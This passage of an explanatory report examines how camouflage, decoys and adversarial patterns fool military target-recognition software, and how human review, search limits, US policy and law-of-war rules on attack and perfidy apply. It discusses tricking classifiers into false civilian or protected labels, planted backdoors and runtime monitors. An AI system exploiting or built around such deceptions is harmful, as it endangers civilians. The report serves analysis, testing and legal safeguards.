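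One option is to require several detections in a row. If the software labels a vehicle as military in a proportion p of frames, and the frames are independent, the average number of frames before it does so n times in a row is

(1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p) × pⁿ)

Dividing by 30 gives the average wait in seconds.

| Vehicle | Frames labelled military | Any one frame | Two in a row | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
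| Plain military truck | 90% | 0.04 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 0.12 seconds |
| Military truck with RAND's assumed pattern | 1% | 3.3 seconds | 5.6 minutes | 9.4 hours |
| Civilian truck | 2% | 1.7 seconds | 85 seconds | 71 minutes |

Requiring three detections in a row barely delays recognition of the plain truck and removes nearly all the false alarms. But it also increases the time needed to detect the patterned truck from RAND's figure of 3.3 seconds to more than nine hours, which makes that truck almost impossible to find.

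All these waits depend on the frames being independent, an assumption that Zhang and colleagues state in a note. Real frames are not independent. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour moves less than a metre between frames, and the paint, sunlight and viewing angle hardly change, so errors tend to persist.

A 99 percent success rate could therefore mean that a pattern hides the truck for all of a ten-minute video except six seconds in a row, while the drone passes through one angle at which the pattern fails. The software would detect the truck 180 times in a row, and the stricter rule would find it as easily as the loose one. If the drone never passed through that angle, neither rule would find the truck.

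Steady errors are worse for civilians than brief ones. An error rate of 2 percent could mean that every civilian truck looks military in one frame out of 50, or that one civilian truck in 50 looks military in every frame, perhaps because it has a green tarpaulin. Requiring three detections in a row would stop nearly all the brief errors but none of the steady ones. Paint and decoys don't change from frame to frame, so the errors they cause are likely to be steady. Requiring detections from clearly different directions would be a better test, although the drone would have to spend time flying around the vehicle.

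The system can also track each object and add up the evidence over several seconds, so that one bad frame doesn't erase the earlier evidence. Uber made a similar change to its software after the Arizona crash, and US crash investigators reported that the updated system would have prevented the collision.

### What human approval can catch

A person who reviews the detections can reject a civilian vehicle before the weapon attacks it. This review should work well against a pattern designed only to fool software, since a printed sheet labelled "tank" doesn't look like a tank to a person. It should work less well against a good decoy, or when the picture is too poor to tell an army truck from a green civilian one.

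A reviewer on the example road might reject 80 percent of the civilian vehicles that the software accepts, and 5 percent of the military ones by mistake. The civilian share of the remaining detections would then fall from 30 to 8 percent with plain trucks, from 56 to 21 percent with striped trucks, and from 73 to 36 percent with the lower threshold. But the lower threshold would also give the reviewer 130 detections to check per 1,000 vehicles, up from 34. If the reviewer rushed and caught only half of the civilian vehicles, the civilian share would be 59 percent, slightly worse than the 56 percent with no reviewer and the original threshold.

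The public cases are anecdotes that don't give a rate, so it is hard to say whether real reviewers come closer to 80 percent or to 50. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made while leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. His platoon had been fighting for 20 hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded.

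The case shows that a trained person can approve a wrong target when several sources agree. The sources may not have been independent, since soldiers who expect an approaching enemy are more likely to see one. The case can't show how well people catch the errors of recognition software, because none was involved. Ramos still thinks a person should make lethal decisions in close ground combat, though he accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings such as the open ocean. He also thinks that software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome.

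People can also miss a wrong label when they rely on the same bad data as the software. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran. The school was labelled a military facility in data that was reportedly outdated. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". If that was true of this strike, human approval did not stop it. The error came from old records, though, and NOTUS mentions no disguise.

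Automation also reduces the number of people who might notice a mistake. CSIS reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small piloted drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds and a commander who decides whether to attack. Armies want autonomy partly because they can't spare so many people for each drone.

Review also shows the army what fools its software. Zhang and colleagues point out that false targets could give the defender examples for immediate retraining. A drone that attacks without review may destroy that evidence along with the target.

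### Limits on where and how long a weapon searches

Limits on area and time work even when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong detection. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its attack within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator.

In the road example with striped trucks, letting each drone check at most 25 vehicles cuts civilian hits from 56 to 32 per 100 drones, and a limit of ten cuts them to 16. With the lower threshold, the 25-vehicle limit cuts them only from 73 to 71, because the drone usually accepts something long before it reaches the limit. Limiting the search therefore helps much more when targets are hidden than when the software accepts too much.

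The choice of area can matter even more. On a road where half the vehicles are military, civilian vehicles would make up only 2 percent of the targets the same software accepts with plain trucks, 6 percent with striped trucks, and 12.5 percent with the lower threshold. Even the highest figure is below the 30 percent for plain trucks on the first road.

This protection depends on the commander knowing who uses the road. An evacuation could fill a military route with civilian cars in a few hours, so a short time limit also helps because the commander's information has less time to become outdated. A small area does not protect the people inside it. The drone in Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians even though investigators believe operators had directed it towards a particular petrol station.

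The directive sets no maximum area or search time, so a commander who intends a weapon to search a whole district for two hours can meet this requirement regardless of the traffic there.

### Second sensors and orders to abort

A second sensor helps only if it can distinguish the target from what the first sensor mistook for it. A thermal camera may expose a cold wooden decoy, but a civilian truck has a hot engine, just as a military truck does. On the example road, a thermal check might wrongly confirm as military many of the civilian vehicles that the ordinary camera had mislabelled. Intercepted radio signals, which the RAND scenario includes, could be more useful if the military trucks were transmitting, but a convoy can turn its radios off.

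An instruction to abort when a detection is uncertain has a similar weakness, because it depends on the software measuring that uncertainty correctly. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a report on testing AI for the US Air Force, warns that models can't reliably detect data unlike their training data. A rule that aborts on low confidence scores would stop a low-scoring error but not a high-scoring one, such as the turtle labelled a rifle.

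If the system examines each image at several sizes, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, it can also flag the image for a person to check when the results disagree, rather than depending on a single score. The National Academies recommend separate monitors that check the AI while it is running and act if its performance drops. Testers can plant a simulated backdoor in a model and see whether the monitor detects the faulty behavior it triggers. Slow changes, such as dirt building up on a sensor, are harder to detect.

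A weapon's options after it aborts depend on its communications. A drone with a radio link can get instructions from its operator, but one without antennas, like those Ukrainian investigators examined, can only end the attack. A single-use drone then has to come down somewhere, so its operators need to choose a safe place in advance.

Each abort also spares the truck, which is what the enemy wanted. If the enemy knows the abort rule, its paint only has to make the software uncertain enough to abort, not hide the truck completely. A commander who loses a drone with every abort has the same reason to relax the rule as to lower the threshold.

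### What US policy and testing guidance require

Directive 3000.09's definition of failure includes failures caused by decoys and other enemy countermeasures. It requires realistic tests to show that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Before formal development of most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify that the design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A second review follows before the weapon enters service.

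Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles by attacking equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike. Human judgment may mean that a person decides where to send a weapon rather than what it hits. The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS also said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 text, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse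 semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons, and that this confusion can lead to dangerous oversights when armies deploy them.

Human judgement also depends on training. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) highlights requirements that operators and commanders understand a system's limitations in realistic conditions, and that its controls be easy for trained operators to understand. If a weapon has no radio link, that understanding can affect only decisions made before launch.

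The directive requires testers to confirm that an army can quickly reprogram the software with new data, as it must when an enemy keeps changing its paint. But later changes must also be tested to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. An army that retrains its detector on striped trucks in four days must then check, just as quickly, whether the new version accepts more civilian trucks as targets. The directive doesn't mention detection thresholds, but a threshold change that raises the share of civilian trucks accepted from 2 to 10 percent should need the same check.

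The National Academies advise the Air Force to have red teams look for likely attacks, including physical camouflage, and then test its systems against those attacks. The Academies concede that testing every possible backdoor trigger is intractable. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, proposes audits with test sets that the developers haven't seen, which would make it harder to tune a detector to pass a known test. After considering how such measures might have changed eight cases from 1988 to 2025, Chateigner concludes that no single safeguard is enough. The road example fits this conclusion, since neither a time limit nor a hurried reviewer does much to make up for a low threshold.

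On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its autonomous weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews after that. A summary by Small Wars Journal (2026) lists respect for the chain of command among the aims of the update. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum also orders faster adoption of AI and reverses several of the previous administration's oversight requirements. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to have been published by early December. The Pentagon may have changed the rules without making them public.

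Opinions differ on how much the revision matters. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. Senator Ruben Gallego worries that the department will move too fast to consider the consequences.

A supplier's safeguards on its AI model could be another barrier, but the Pentagon has tried to remove them. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

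The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law, though it doesn't define the human judgement it calls for. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety tests. DefenseScoop notes that the department currently discloses little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed.

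## Who is responsible under the law of war

The Pentagon's rules bind only the army that uses a weapon, but an enemy who misleads the weapon also has legal duties. For example, one army's pattern might lead the other army's drone to hit civilian cars. Under the law of war, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), the strictest duties to protect civilians fall on whoever carries out an "attack". Kwik worries that each side will call the other the attacker and that neither will take the required precautions.

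### Attacks, precautions and ruses

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that more than 170 states have joined. The United States and Israel have not. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Computer scientists use the word more broadly, so a hiding attack on a detector may not be an attack under this definition.

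The principle of distinction requires armies to direct their operations only against military targets. The duty to take precautions requires an attacker to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose methods that reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Under the rule of proportionality, an attacker may not go ahead if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military gain.

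An army that isn't attacking has looser duties. It must take constant care to spare civilians in all its military operations (Article 57) and do what is feasible to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks (Article 58). But it doesn't have to weigh civilian harm against military gain, so neither does the maker of a disguise if the disguise is not an attack.

The law permits ruses, which include camouflage, decoys and false signals. Corn (2026), in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, cites the dummy parachutists the Allies dropped on D-Day to draw German forces away from the beaches. Some landed where civilians lived. Corn, a former US Army lawyer, considers the law on such deceptions poorly defined and highly dependent on the facts.

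Perfidy is the main kind of deception that the law of war forbids. Article 37 bans killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by leading him to believe that the law entitles him to protection or obliges him to give it, with the intent to betray that belief. The classic example is faking a surrender and then opening fire.

### Kwik's model

Kwik starts from the Oslo Manual, which a group of experts published in 2020 as a non-binding statement of the law. Under the manual, a hacker who takes control of an enemy weapon becomes responsible for how he uses it. A painted pattern gives its maker much less control, since he can't steer the drone or choose when it fires, but he may be able to influence what it fires at.

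The first step in Kwik's model is to look at effects. Many states and experts accept that a cyber operation is an attack if its foreseeable results include death, injury or damage, even though the code itself isn't violent. Kwik applies the same reasoning to disguises such as stickers, which aren't violent either.

Whether the disguise is an attack depends next on what its maker wanted or expected the enemy's weapon to do. If the maker wanted the weapon to hit civilians or the enemy's own troops, the disguise is an attack. If the maker only wanted it to waste ammunition or work badly, the disguise is still an attack if the maker could reasonably foresee death, injury or property damage as a result.

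A maker who counts as the attacker has an attacker's duties. For example, an army that plans to make an enemy gun fire on the enemy's own tanks must consider who lives near those tanks and, if it can, trigger the error when few civilians are around.

The table compares this with the Oslo Manual, as Kwik reads it.

| What the maker intends or foresees | Attacker under the Oslo Manual | Attacker under Kwik's model |
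|---|---|---|
| Intends the weapon to hit a target of the maker's choice | Maker | Maker |
| Intends the weapon to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately | Maker | Maker |
| Foresees indiscriminate strikes but doesn't intend them | Weapon's user | Maker |

In the last case, the manual says only that the maker may have breached the general duties of Articles 57 and 58. Kwik goes further because even a careful user often can't detect such a pattern before the weapon makes its mistake, so only the maker can protect civilians. This reason is weaker for the large, bright patches in most of the vehicle experiments, which people can see. But seeing a patch doesn't reveal how the software will label it, and nobody is watching when a drone has no radio link.

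### Three disguises

A pattern that hides a truck from a drone is not an attack in Kwik's model, because it makes the drone less likely to fire. He mentions a broader view, on which seriously weakening an enemy's military capacity is itself an attack, but thinks adopting it would change little in practice because hiding adds little risk for civilians.

That is too optimistic for a drone that keeps searching. On the example road, hiding the military trucks made such a drone more likely to hit a civilian vehicle. A camouflage maker who knew how the drones worked could foresee this, and might then count as an attacker under Kwik's own reasoning. But the drone's user should remain the attacker, because the paint doesn't make any civilian vehicle look military and the user chose to let the drone keep searching.

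A decoy tank in an empty field is a lawful ruse. Its maker wants the enemy to strike it but has no reason to expect that the strike will hurt anyone. If the same decoy stands next to an occupied farmhouse, its maker could count as the attacker under Kwik's model and have a duty to weigh the danger to the people inside.

However, decoys usually stand on ground that their maker controls, which may affect whether using one counts as an attack. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, from NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, analyses missiles that a defending state hacks in flight. It concludes that a state that redirects a missile onto people under its own control has not attacked them in the legal sense, because an attack must be "against the adversary". By that reasoning, the maker of the farmhouse decoy has not attacked the civilians there either, but it may still have breached its duty to protect them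 and their right to life under human rights law.

The third case is a pattern that makes drones mistake civilian cars for military vehicles. If the maker wants the drones to hit the cars, Kwik would treat the pattern like the toy turtles in his story. The maker has attacked civilians through the enemy's weapon, which is unlawful and may be a war crime. If the maker only wants to use up the enemy's drones, it is still the attacker as long as it could foresee the strikes, as it plainly could if it put the pattern on cars that people drive. Under the Oslo Manual, the drones' user would still be the attacker when the maker only wants to use up the drones.

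A pattern meant only to hide a truck might also make a detector mislabel the civilian cars around it. Hardly any experiments have measured this side effect, so the pattern's maker could often truthfully say they didn't expect it. But Kwik's test covers harm that is *reasonably* foreseeable, so ignorance may be a poor excuse if a simple trial would have revealed the problem. Kwik doesn't settle how likely the harm must be to count as foreseeable. In his example of harm that is too remote, someone tampers with a model to make it quicker to fire, but the enemy won't use it until the following month, in circumstances nobody can predict.

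### Influence and control

In August 2026, William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, responded to Kwik's work in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* He calls his thoughts preliminary, and he welcomes Kwik's newly funded research project more than he disputes Kwik's model. Boothby sees a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of an enemy missile and uses it to do harm. If the state merely deflects the missile without directing it at another target, he finds it difficult to call that an attack, and the state that fired the missile remains the violent actor.

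Boothby leaves open the many cases between taking control of a weapon and only deflecting it. Most decoys fall in this range because they don't take control of the weapon but do give it a particular place to strike.

In earlier work Boothby called a deflection a "parry" and argued that someone who parries a weapon is not trying to use it as his own. Kwik gives more weight to whether the maker could foresee where the violence would go. If an army with no particular target in mind made an enemy swarm fire wildly in a town, Boothby would probably call this a parry. Kwik would call it an attack if the army could foresee the harm.

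Corn also gives most weight to actual control, and he doubts that corrupting an enemy's decisions amounts to control. He warns that if responsibility shifts to the maker, the weapon's user might claim to be free of its own duty to take precautions.

Kwik anticipates part of this objection. He argues that even when the disguise's maker is the attacker, the user must monitor its weapons, intervene if they endanger civilians and make them resistant to disguises. These duties are weaker than an attacker's, so Corn has a point. But a user can't know before launch that a disguise will shift responsibility to the enemy, so in practice it has to take an attacker's precautions anyway. Article 51 also provides that one side's violations don't release the other from its duties to civilians. If an army sends a badly tested drone over a busy road and its enemy has marked the cars there, both can have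 broken the law.

Any test based on what the maker foresaw will be hard to apply afterwards. The maker will keep its plans secret and can remove a pattern once it has worked. Kwik suggests inferring intent from the design. If someone planted a backdoor that produces one precise error at a chosen moment, the result was almost certainly deliberate. A printed pattern is weaker evidence, because the patches in the *APRICOT* photographs seldom produced the label their designers wanted. The user's records may be the only evidence of what the software reported, and a drone that destroys itself may leave none. Kwik accepts these difficulties and says his model mainly serves armies that want to obey the law and need to know their duties.

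### When only the software sees a red cross

A crew commits perfidy if it paints a red cross on an ammunition truck, drives up to an enemy position and opens fire. Suppose the truck instead carries a pattern that looks meaningless to people but makes the enemy's software label it an ambulance. An autonomous gun holds its fire, although no person has mistaken the truck for an ambulance, and the crew kills the soldiers behind the gun.

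Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, argued that such a trick may not be perfidy as lawyers currently understand the term. Article 37 refers to confidence and belief, and she concluded that software can have neither. Kwik (2024) preferred the same answer, reasoning that a machine only executes its programming. He thought the argument for perfidy was stronger if the false label led a human operator to cancel a strike.

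Experts drafting the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to the law on cyber operations, disagreed about whether killing an enemy by hacking his pacemaker would be perfidy. According to Price (2020), most of them thought it would, but others objected that "confidence presupposes human involvement". Price agrees with the objectors.

In June 2026, Kwik and Velenczei, writing with the military-law researcher Samuel White, each reversed their earlier position. Their article, the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, describes a convoy of uncrewed vehicles that transmits the signals of a medical convoy. The enemy's software holds fire, and the convoy launches drones that kill people. They argue that software relies on a signal, in the legally relevant sense, if it treats a target as protected and spares it for that reason. They would apply this even to patterns that no person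 could read as a sign, as long as someone designed them to exploit the enemy's restraint.

The best argument against letting an enemy exploit the restraints programmed into weapons has been called the compliance paradox. The more faithfully an army programs its weapons to spare ambulances, the easier those weapons are for a dishonest enemy to exploit. If the law allowed this, armies would have a reason to remove the restraint, and real ambulances would be in more danger.

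This is the more convincing answer, at least where software makes the decision alone. The wording of Article 37 is an obstacle, but the software operates on behalf of an army that set it up to obey the law, so an enemy who deceives it is abusing that army's good faith. This is still an argument by scholars, though, and Kwik wrote in 2024 that no binding law deals specifically with disguises aimed at AI.

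Much depends on the label that the pattern makes the software assign. Striped paint that only makes a truck harder to recognise is ordinary camouflage, because it doesn't make the truck look like something with protected status. Article 37 lists pretending to be a civilian as an example of perfidy, so the hull patches that Reifschneider tested could raise a question of perfidy if they made software classify an explosive boat as a fishing boat and the boat then killed a ship's crew. The maker of a pattern may know only that the enemy's weapon doesn't fire, and not which label its software assigns. Kwik thinks intent would be easier to establish if the maker had deliberately aimed for a protected label.

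The ban in Article 37 also requires that the deception lead to someone being killed, injured or captured, so it does not cover a crew that uses a false "ambulance" label only to drive past unharmed. Separate rules forbid the misuse of protective emblems, but Kwik leaves open whether a label that exists only inside a computer could break them. He is also unsure whether a pattern that makes software count dozens of imaginary civilians around a target is human shielding. His first instinct is that it is not, because it puts no real civilians in danger.

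### What the weapon's user must foresee

An army that uses recognition software has to take foreseeable deception into account. Kwik cites Boothby's view that Article 57 requires doing everything feasible to keep a weapon robust against known kinds of interference that would make it indiscriminate. CCDCOE similarly argues that the duty to take precautions could include securing a missile against hackers, but concedes that states have not explicitly accepted this. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so the law doesn't require a detector that can't be fooled.

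An army can foresee more as it gains experience. The first time a pattern makes a drone misidentify buses as tanks, the drone's user may have had no way to predict it. If the user learns what happened and sends the same drone over the same roads, it would struggle to argue that a second such strike was unforeseeable. Kwik writes that commanders may normally rely on their army's earlier review of a weapon, but must watch for signs in the field that the enemy has compromised it. They also need to know whether a drone that can't find a disguised truck will go on to target civilian traffic.

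*Risks to IHL Compliance* (Kwik, 2026) presents a toolkit meant to help developers, evaluators, commanders and operators with such questions. Kwik lists factors such as enemy activity, the presence of civilians and how fast the surroundings change. He also questions the simple rule that a system unable to distinguish civilians is unlawful, since an army might use it in a desert. Whether a weapon is lawful can depend on where it is used, so a commander can't rely on a general certificate of accuracy. Kwik planned to release the toolkit in the last quarter of 2026.

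### Reviewing new weapons

Article 36 requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Compliance seems poor. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to carry out such reviews. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy but does not accept that Article 36 binds it. States usually keep the results secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers considered enemy disguises.

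Buchan gives the example of an enemy who changes the appearance of a school bus so that software mistakes it for a military transport. He argues that if technical experts can't show that a system is predictable and secure, reviewers may have to restrict it to defensive use, stable surroundings or direct human control. If no restriction is enough, they may have to reject the system.

A useful review would therefore test for patterns that make civilian vehicles look military and for false signals of protected status, as well as for camouflage that hides tanks. The testers should report the errors each one causes separately, not as a single accuracy score.

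Velenczei has proposed a four-step review for weapons that could learn by trial and error to fake a surrender or a medical signal. According to NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop* (2026), an account of a meeting in Singapore that April, reviewers would examine which signals the weapon can send and what its training rewards. They would then have a red team test it and require human oversight wherever protected signals are involved. Her proposal concerns weapons that deceive, but a red team could use the same exercise to test how easily false signals fool a weapon.

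Frequent retraining complicates weapons review. Buchan argues that a modified weapon needs a new review only if the change is material. Making a drone lighter to save fuel, for instance, would not require one. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, which he considers unnecessary. If an army retrains a detector on striped trucks, it can't tell whether this seemingly minor change is material until it has checked how the detector now classifies civilian trucks.

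Buchan also sees reviews as a way to tell commanders how they can lawfully use a complicated weapon. For recognition software, that advice could include which disguises fooled it and where such an error would be most dangerous.

### A manual in preparation

Lawyers are drafting a guide that may cover these disputes, the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*. The law professors Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts lead the project, which is based at the US Military Academy at West Point. Drafting began in January 2025, and Kwik is on the team. At the Singapore workshop, Watts named vulnerabilities in AI systems as one of four main challenges the project is examining. A panel there discussed, but did not resolve, whether existing rules on commanders' responsibility can handle decisions that people and machines share.

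The manual will not create new law. Watts said it should capture a broad range of reasonable legal views instead of promoting one, so it may set out Kwik's and Boothby's positions without choosing between them. The drafters also plan to consult states, whose views carry more legal weight than scholars' views. The Lieber Institute expects the project to continue into 2027, and NUS CIL lists the manual for publication in 2028.
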